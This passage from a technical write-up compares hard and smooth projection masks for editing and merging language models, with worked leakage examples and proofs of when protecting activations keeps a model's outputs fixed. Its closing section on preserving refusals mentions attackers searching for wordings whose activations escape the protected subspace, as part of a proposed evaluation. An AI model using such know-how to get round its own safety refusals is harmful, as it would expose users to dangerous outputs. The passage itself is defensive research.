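| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.031 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.029 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The hard mask removes the whole edit at 0.031 and none of it at 0.029, while the smooth masks treat these two directions almost alike. The smooth masks differ from each other most along stronger directions. The sigmoid reaches a weight of 0.99 at twice the midpoint, but the ridge form reaches it only at ten times.

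If the proposed edit has size 1 along every direction, the squared leakage, in millionths, is:

| Relative singular value | No mask | Hard step | Sigmoid | Ridge form | Scaled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 474 |
| 0.05 | 2,500 | 0 | 5 | 175 | 342 |
| 0.031 | 961 | 0 | 205 | 225 | 232 |
| 0.029 | 841 | 841 | 244 | 225 | 218 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 81 | 57 |
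| Total | 1,014,402 | 941 | 545 | 775 | 1,323 |
| Sum of surviving fractions | 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.34 |

All four masks remove more than 99.8% of the leakage. The hard mask and the sigmoid keep the same total amount of the edit, but the sigmoid leaks 42% less. This example favours smooth masks, because two of the six directions are right next to the cutoff.

The ranking also depends on which directions the proposed edit is largest along. Training steps point along the new task's activations, which often resemble the old ones, so the raw edit tends to be largest along strong directions. If we make its size along each direction proportional to the singular value, with size 1 along the strongest, the leakage is 0.7 millionths for the hard mask, 0.4 for the sigmoid and 2.3 for the ridge form. The ridge form now leaks most because it leaves a small fraction of the edit along the strongest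 directions, where the edit is largest.

The ridge form does best when there are many weak directions. Suppose the layer has another 1,000 directions, each with a relative singular value of 0.02, and the edit has size 1 along each of them. Their total leakage is 0.40 with the hard mask, 0.27 with the sigmoid and 0.19 with the ridge form. The hard mask leaks the most because it protects none of them. All three totals are far larger than the leakage from the six original directions combined. BetaEdit's experiments suggest that such leakage can accumulate until it damages a language model.

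A more general comparison uses the worst leakage that an edit of size 1 can cause along any single direction. With the midpoint at singular value m, a hard mask can leak up to m², just below the cutoff. The ridge form leaks at most 0.25m², at the midpoint, and CRANE's sigmoid leaks at most about 0.33m², slightly below the midpoint. Halving the hard mask's cutoff would lower its limit to 0.25m² too, but would remove the edit along more directions.

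### The scale of the cutoff

Papers often change a mask's shape and the scale of its cutoff at the same time. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) protects enough directions to cover a chosen share of the energy, AlphaEdit protects directions whose eigenvalues exceed an absolute threshold, and CRANE measures each singular value relative to the largest. Any of these scales could be used with a hard or a smooth mask.

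The choice of cutoff rule can greatly change how many directions are protected. In the example with six directions, the strongest holds 98.6% of the energy, so a 97% energy rule protects only that one. A 99% rule protects two directions, and a 99.7% rule protects three. A cutoff at 3% of the largest singular value protects four.

Adding the 1,000 weak directions reverses which rule protects more directions. Together they hold 28% of the energy, so a 97% energy rule now protects 900 directions, while the relative cutoff still protects only four. Unlike a relative cutoff, an energy rule limits the total energy left unprotected.

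Absolute cutoffs have another problem, because the eigenvalues of XXᵀ grow with the number of activations. A direction with an average energy of e has an eigenvalue of ne after n activations. The table shows what happens to a direction with an average energy of one millionth when the cutoff, or the ridge constant c, is 0.01:

| Activations | Eigenvalue of XXᵀ | Hard step | Ridge form |
|---|---|---|---|
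| 1,000 | 0.001 | Free | w = 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | At the cutoff | w = 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Protected | w = 0.91 |

Dividing XXᵀ by n removes this dependence. Conceptors do this, but OWM does not. Even after averaging, an absolute cutoff depends on the scale of the activations. If one layer's activations are twice as long as another's, its eigenvalues are four times as large, so the same cutoff is stricter for that layer. Energy shares and relative cutoffs avoid both problems.

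Fang and colleagues write AlphaEdit's matrix as a sum over 100,000 keys and apply a fixed cutoff of 0.01. If their code uses a sum, their test with a tenth of the data also raised the cutoff tenfold relative to the average energy. The fall in specificity could then come partly from protecting fewer directions, not just from a poorer sample. If the code takes an average, as MEMIT's does, the test isolates the effect of sample size.

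The description of BetaEdit is also unclear about scale. Liu and colleagues say they apply a cutoff of 0.02 to a matrix that already includes the factor λ₁, and they set λ₂ to 10. Taken literally, this means the restored leakage penalty initially removes at most 0.02/(0.02 + 10), or 0.2%, of the edit along any free direction. A change that small could hardly explain why Llama 3 collapsed without the penalty, so the code probably applies the cutoff before multiplying by λ₁.

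With that reading, the formula fits the experiments well. For a free direction with an energy of 0.01, the ridge weight is 1% when λ₁ is 10 and 91% when λ₁ is 10,000. Llama 3 collapsed at the lower setting, and many edits failed to take effect at the higher one.

With a relative cutoff, a stronger top direction weakens the protection of all the others. That direction may mostly reflect the average activation, which the methods don't subtract. CRANE's implementation removes about 1% of the edit along a direction with a tiny singular value, but none of it along a direction outside the span of the recorded activations. Because of this small jump, even CRANE's mask is not perfectly continuous.

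### Sensitivity to noise

Zhu and colleagues chose a sigmoid because a hard mask can change abruptly when the data or the cutoff changes slightly. If a new sample moved the direction at 0.031 in the example to 0.029, the fraction of the edit kept in that direction would jump from 0 to 1 with the hard mask, but rise by less than 0.1 with the sigmoid or the ridge form.

If noise changes the matrix XXᵀ by N, the ridge mask as a whole changes by at most ‖N‖/c, where ‖N‖ is the largest singular value of N. A hard mask has no such bound, because an arbitrarily small change in XXᵀ can move a direction across the cutoff.

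Sasfi, Eising and Dörfler (2026), in *Soft projections for robust data-driven control*, analyse a closely related problem in control engineering, where the aim is to steer a system using recordings of its past behaviour instead of a model. Noise-free recordings of a linear system all lie in one subspace, but noise adds components in every direction, just as it does for activations. They estimate the projector onto the true subspace with the ridge form H(HᵀH + δI)⁻¹Hᵀ, where the columns of H are the noisy recordings and δ is the ridge constant.

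Let H be the sum of a clean part S and noise N. In the unweighted case, the error of the estimated projector is at most

(2‖S‖‖N‖ + ‖N‖²)/(h² + δ) + δ/(q² + δ),

where h is the smallest singular value of H and q is the smallest nonzero singular value of S. Raising δ reduces the first term, which comes from noise, but increases the second, which comes from protecting the true directions less than fully.

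Suppose the clean part's singular values run from 8 to 10, the noise has size 0.1 and h is close to zero. The bound is about 2 with δ = 1, 0.32 with δ = 14 and 0.48 with δ = 50. The error can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at δ = 1 but useful at a moderate δ such as 14.

A hard projector with the wrong number of dimensions always has a worst-case error of 1. Sasfi and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid estimating the subspace explicitly. They also cite earlier work in which explicit estimation generally performed worse than regularised control. One of their own soft-projection controllers also performed better in a case study.

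The result only partly carries over to neural networks. The worst-case error counts every direction equally, but leakage depends on each direction's energy. Wrongly leaving out one very weak direction gives an error of 1 but may cause almost no leakage. The analysis also assumes that the weak directions are noise around a true subspace. In a language model, a weak direction may carry a real but rare feature that the developer wants to protect.

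When many directions lie close to a hard cutoff, a new sample will usually push some above it and others below. The mask may then change a lot while the total leakage changes only a little. If a wide gap separates strong and weak directions, a hard cutoff inside the gap is already stable. So the advantage of a smooth mask depends on how many directions are near the cutoff and how much each one affects the model's behaviour.

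### Partial weights during training

During training, a partial weight only slows learning, which is why He and Jaeger added a penalty on weight changes to their conceptor method.

Suppose the new task needs a change of size 1 along a single direction, and each unmasked step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. A smooth mask with a weight of 0.9 removes 90% of each step, so each step closes only a hundredth of the gap. The change reaches 0.63 after 100 steps and 0.99 after 500, by which point the mask has protected almost nothing. A hard mask on that direction would have kept the change at zero.

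The mask is more effective if the network can learn the task another way. Suppose a free direction would serve the new task as well as the protected one. Learning along the free direction is ten times as fast, so the protected direction supplies only 9% of the change by the time the loss reaches zero. A smooth mask thus favours free directions where they are useful, but still lets the network use protected ones when it has no alternative. This helps explain how Scaled Gradient Projection could improve learning with only slightly more forgetting.

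The number of training steps therefore also affects how much protection a smooth mask gives. A developer who trains for longer may need a stricter mask or a separate limit on the size of the edit. A hard mask keeps the protected directions unchanged however long training lasts.

### Exact zeros and combining masks

The exact zeros of a hard mask are also useful when a model receives many edits. If each edit has no component along a direction, their sum has none either, so several developers can make edits separately with the same projector and then add them. *FedAlphaEdit* studies this kind of merging and contrasts it with earlier work on successive edits to a single model.

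Partial weights don't have this property. If 100 edits all point the same way, their sum is 100 times as large as one of them and the squared leakage is 10,000 times as large. For the direction at 0.1 in the example, the ridge form's leakage rises from 68 millionths to 0.68, while the hard mask's stays at zero. But the hard mask doesn't protect the weaker direction at 0.029, where its leakage rises from 841 millionths to 8.41, compared with 2.25 for the ridge form.

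Hard masks are also simple to combine, as in GPM, because a program needs only the protected directions and can discard their singular values.

Ridge masks also combine exactly, but need more information. If a direction has weights of w₁ and w₂ for two tasks, then

w/(1 − w) = w₁/(1 − w₁) + w₂/(1 − w₂)

for the combined weight w, because w/(1 − w) = s²/c and the energies add up. Weights of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to 9 and 1, which add up to 10 and give a combined weight of 0.91. This simple rule applies when c is the same for both tasks and they share the same directions. In general, the program adds the two XXᵀ matrices and computes the mask again, so it has to store a full d × d matrix.

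OWM's batch-by-batch update does this calculation without a new decomposition. Its matrix P equals c(XXᵀ + cI)⁻¹, and a standard identity for adding one column to X gives the update that Shen and colleagues list. A hard mask has no equally simple update, because a new activation may change which directions are above the cutoff. The sigmoid mask requires pooling the activations and finding the largest singular value again.

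### Experiments that vary the shape

Saha and Roy's tests with different values of b come closest to a direct comparison. Partial weights gave higher accuracy in these tests, but raising b also increases the total amount of protection, so the results don't show that a smooth curve is better than a hard cutoff that lets through the same amount of the edit.

In BetaEdit's ablations, Llama 3 and Qwen3 failed without the restored penalty, which is good evidence against leaving everything below the cutoff unprotected. But all the ablations kept the hard projector, so they don't show that the strong directions need a smooth mask.

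Zhu and colleagues compared CRANE's sigmoid with other mask shapes only in a diagnostic plot, where the masks also differ in how strictly they protect. One alternative, w = (s/s_max)², gives a weight of only 0.01 at a relative singular value of 0.1, where the sigmoid gives nearly 1. In the example with six directions, that mask leaks 26 times as much as the sigmoid. Much of any difference between the two would therefore come from how much they protect.

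Zhu and colleagues also tested AIM, an earlier merging method with a weaker smooth mask. AIM protects individual input channels instead of singular directions. It ranks them by how active they are and removes at most 60% of the edit, along the most active channel. The team applied it to two standard merging methods, Task Arithmetic and TIES. The table shows how many of the 195 Roo-Eval exercises each version solved at the first attempt:

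| Merging method | 30B: without AIM | 30B: with AIM | 80B: without AIM | 80B: with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 92 | 91 | 153 | 157 |
| TIES | 92 | 88 | 154 | 149 |

The mask made little difference and helped in only one of four cases. A smooth mask is therefore not enough by itself, although AIM and CRANE differ in both which activations they protect and how strongly they protect them.

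None of these experiments changes the shape of the mask while holding the directions, the midpoint and the size of the surviving edit fixed. CRANE would be convenient for this test. Raising k while keeping t at 0.03 would gradually turn the sigmoid into a hard step, and the developer could rescale each masked edit to the same size before adding it to the model. Repeating the merges with several calibration samples would also show whether the hard version's results vary more than the smooth version's. The merges take little compute, so most of it would go to running the benchmarks.

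## Conditions under which projection keeps a whole model's behaviour fixed

The condition Dx = 0 concerns one layer, but a model's behaviour depends on all of them. If a developer edits only one layer, the condition is enough to keep the model's output the same. The earlier layers are unchanged, so the edited layer receives the same activation as before and gives the same output, and the later layers then do too. If a developer edits several layers, the same conclusion requires a layer-by-layer argument.

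### From one layer to the whole model

Wang and colleagues prove the result for a network of linear layers with nonlinear functions between them. The argument is an induction:

1. The first layer receives the protected input itself, which no edit can change. The layer's edit gives zero on that input, so its output stays the same.
2. The nonlinear function that follows receives the same numbers as before and therefore produces the same result.
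3. The second layer now receives exactly the activation that the developer recorded before editing. Its edit gives zero on that activation, so its output stays the same too.
4. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the model's final output.

The nonlinear functions can have any form, as long as the edits don't alter them, and the edits can be of any size. The outputs also stay fixed throughout training, by a second induction over the training steps. The first projected step leaves every protected activation unchanged, so the recorded activations are still correct for the second step, and the same holds for each later step.

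Many other continual learning methods don't have this property. Hess and colleagues found that, even when training continued on all the earlier data, a network's accuracy on its first task dropped sharply each time a new task began, then recovered. They tried to prevent these drops with a weaker projection, which removes only the part of a step that would raise the average loss on stored old examples. It brought no clear and consistent benefit.

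The induction also works for transformers, but attention combines activations from several tokens, so each edit must give zero at every token position in the protected prompt. The developer must also protect or freeze every other parameter. The induction fails if a bias or normalisation constant changes, or if the developer edits a matrix without having recorded its activations.

Protecting a prompt fixes the probabilities only for the first token of the answer. That token then becomes a new input with its own activations, so the calibration set must also include the answer's tokens to keep the whole answer the same.

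A model's behaviour may change even if its existing outputs stay fixed, because the model may gain new outputs. When an image classifier learns additional classes, an old photograph can keep the same score for every old class and still receive a new label because a new class scores higher. This may explain part of the forgetting that Yoo and colleagues measured even when they protected most input directions.

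Zero change at every layer is enough to keep a model's behaviour fixed, but it isn't necessary, because changes in different layers can cancel. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives a condition for the whole network. If a network fits an old task perfectly, the later rise in its squared-error loss on that task is half the average squared change in its output on the task's inputs, regardless of how its internal layers changed.

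### How small errors travel

With an approximate null space, each edited layer leaks a little, and later layers carry the error onward. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for this while deciding how strongly to edit different kinds of attention layer in CRANE. Let eₗ be the difference between the edited and original models' running representations at layer l. Let mₗ be the change that the layer's own edit causes on its original activation. For small errors,

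eₗ₊₁ ≈ (I + Jₗ)eₗ + mₗ,

where the matrix Jₗ describes how the layer's output responds to a small change in its input. The identity matrix I appears because a transformer adds each layer's output to the running representation. The final error is therefore the sum of the leakage from every layer, after all the later layers have transformed it.

Suppose a model has 48 layers, as CRANE's smaller model does, and each layer adds an error of size m. If later layers pass errors on at their original size, the total can reach 48m. If each layer shrinks the errors it receives by 5%, the limit is about 18m, and if each enlarges them by 5%, it is about 188m. These totals assume all the errors point the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions and kept their size, the total would be about 7m.

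The formula leaves out a further effect, which a two-layer example can show. The second layer has weights (1, 1) and normally receives the activation (3, 4), so its output is 7. Its edit is (0.64, −0.48), which gives zero on (3, 4). Now suppose that leakage in the first layer changes the activation to (3.1, 4):

| Activation entering layer 2 | Edit in layer 2 | Output from original weights | Added by the edit | Total output |
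|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.64, −0.48) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| (3.1, 4) | None | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (3.1, 4) | (0.64, −0.48) | 7.1 | 0.064 | 7.164 |
| (3.1, 4) | (6.4, −4.8) | 7.1 | 0.64 | 7.74 |

The second layer's projector protects (3, 4) but not (3.1, 4), so its edit now adds its own error. The formula omits this term because it is the product of two small quantities, but the last row shows that it can dominate when the edit is large.

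A developer who edits the layers in order can rerun the protected inputs after each edit and build the next projector from the new activations. In the example, this would remove the added 0.064 but not the 0.1 that the original weights pass on.

In continual learning, the old data may no longer be available to rerun. Kong and colleagues point out that interference from one task then makes later estimates of the null space less accurate. They therefore favour directions that were free in both the previous estimate and the new one. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, this improved backward transfer from −7.67 to −3.66 points. But choosing directions at random from the two estimates improved it to −5.81, so nearly half of the benefit probably came from leaving fewer directions free.

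Rounding also introduces error. Huang and colleagues compute the RAIN-Merging edit in 64-bit precision but store the merged weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. For example, the edit (0.0064, −0.0048) gives zero on (3, 4). If it is added to two weights that both equal 1, the nearest BF16 values are 1.0078 and 0.9961, so the stored edit is (0.0078, −0.0039). This shifts the output on (3, 4) by about 0.008, compared with 0.03 for the unprojected edit (0.01, 0). In a real layer, thousands of rounding errors partly cancel. Huang and colleagues found that computing the merge in higher precision helped consistently but modestly.

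### Protecting only some tokens

RAIN-Merging protects only the markers around a model's reasoning, and CRANE protects only format tokens and their close neighbours. Other tokens in the text can still affect the protected ones through attention.

An attention head's output at token t is

oₜ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where vᵢ is a vector computed from token i, and aᵢ is the share of attention that token t gives to it. Suppose a marker gives 70% of its attention to an earlier word and 30% to itself. An edit gives zero on the marker's activation but raises one entry of the earlier word's vector from 2 to 3. The head's output at the marker then changes by 0.7, although the marker's own activation was fully protected. The next matrix receives an activation that the developer never recorded, and the induction fails.

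This is a problem for the proof that Huang and colleagues give for RAIN-Merging. They want to limit the change u in the scores that determine which token the model writes at a marker. Their bound is

‖u‖ ≤ C₁‖direct effect of the edit at the markers‖ + C₂‖edit‖²,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Projection makes the first term zero, which leaves only a term that is very small for small edits. But the bound assumes that the edit's effects on other tokens don't reach the markers in proportion to the size of the edit, and the attention example shows that they can. The merged model closed its reasoning correctly in every test response, but this proof doesn't explain why.

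Protecting all the tokens would restore the guarantee, but it would leave little or no room for the edit. If each of RAIN-Merging's 150 calibration examples had 1,000 tokens, the projection would have to protect 150,000 activations instead of about 300, and the exact null space would almost certainly disappear. Protecting every token would also defeat the merge's purpose, which is to change what the model writes between and after the markers.

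### New inputs and unintended protection

Calibration sets can't contain every input that matters. For an activation x outside the set, Yoo and colleagues bound the change in a layer's output. In terms of the projected edit DP, the bound is

‖DPx‖ ≤ ‖DP‖ × ‖Px‖,

where ‖DP‖ is the most that the edit can stretch any vector of length one, and Px is the part of x outside the protected subspace. With the edit (0.64, −0.48), ‖DP‖ is 0.8. The activation (3.5, 4) has an unprotected part of length 0.4, so its output changes by at most 0.32. For (4, 3), the unprotected part has length 1.4 and the limit is 1.12.

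A developer can compute ‖Px‖, the length of the unprotected part of an activation, for any new prompt without knowing the correct answer. The protected share of an activation's energy makes coverage look better than it is, because energy is squared length. When AlphaSteer's calibration set left out mathematics, 92% of a mathematics activation's energy was protected, but the unprotected part was still 28% as long as the whole activation.

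Protection covers every weighted sum of the recorded activations, so it also applies to inputs that nobody chose to protect. This helps when the input is a paraphrase of a protected prompt, but it is a drawback when the developer wants to change the model's behaviour on that input.

This wider protection may not last beyond one layer. Suppose the edits to a network protect the input (1, −1), and the first layer passes this input unchanged to a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer receives (1, 0), so its edit protects that direction. The input (−1, 1) is a multiple of the protected one, so the first layer's edit has no effect on it. But the second layer then receives (0, 1), which is entirely unprotected. A new input gets the full guarantee only if its activations lie in the protected subspace at every edited layer.

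### Running out of room

Adding more prompts, tokens or tasks to the calibration set improves coverage but leaves fewer directions for the edit. Störk studies this trade-off in networks where only the final linear layer learns. If each task occupies r directions that no other task uses, a layer with d dimensions has no free directions left after about d/r tasks. With 768 dimensions and 50 directions per task, that is about 15 tasks. Tasks that share directions use up the space more slowly, but they can conflict.

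Störk proves that if two tasks need different weights along a direction that both use, no edit can reach the new task's best solution without harming the old task. For example, the old task might need an output of 3 for the activation (1, 0) while the new task needs 5. Projection keeps the output at 3, so the new task fails. If both tasks need 3, sharing the direction does no harm. The new task can still improve through any free directions that affect its loss.

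Störk's method therefore lets tasks share directions when they agree and protects directions when the tasks conflict. On handwritten digits split into tasks, it reached about 98% accuracy with almost no forgetting, matching the best comparable method.

Hess and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, write that orthogonal projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Saliencro and colleagues describe more mixed results. InfLoRA, which trains only in directions that old tasks use little, did worse than unprotected training on the misleading photographs of ImageNet-A, but better on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Overlap therefore makes learning harder, but protection can still give better results overall when unprotected training would cause a lot of forgetting.

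### Fixed answers and fixed tendencies

Even if every condition holds, the induction shows only that the model's outputs stay the same on the inputs it covers. Developers usually want to preserve something broader, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests however users word them. A new wording produces new activations, which the projection may not protect, and a small change in the model's output scores can turn a refusal into an answer.

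There is some evidence that protection extends beyond the calibration set. GuardSpace's projector was calibrated on toxic sentence openings, but it also kept harmful answers rare on direct malicious requests. CRANE's projection prevented most stray format markers in programming exercises. However, neither experiment compared different wordings of the same request.

To claim that an edit preserves refusals in general, a developer would need to test several things:

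- Keep whole types of wording out of the calibration set, such as other languages, role-play and requests spread over several messages. Prompts held back at random may be too similar to the calibration prompts.
- Give the original and edited models the same prompts and count the refusals lost and gained, because an unchanged average can hide changes in both directions.
- Include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise appear to pass.
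- Search for attacks on the edited model itself. An attacker can look for wordings whose activations fall outside the protected subspace.
- Compare the result with an unprojected edit of the same size and with one projected away from random directions. Otherwise, the refusals may have survived only because the edit was small.

The developer could then check whether the prompts that lost their refusals had unusually large unprotected parts. If so, adding similar prompts to the calibration set should help. If well-covered prompts also lost their refusals, errors passed between layers or changes at unprotected tokens would be more likely causes.

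The original model's mistakes also need checking, because exact protection would preserve them. If the model already answers a disguised dangerous request, protecting that prompt's activations will keep it answering.

The number of test prompts limits how strong the claim can be. If none of 500 independently sampled prompts loses its refusal, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. This upper bound applies only to prompts from the same source, not to ones an attacker has optimised.
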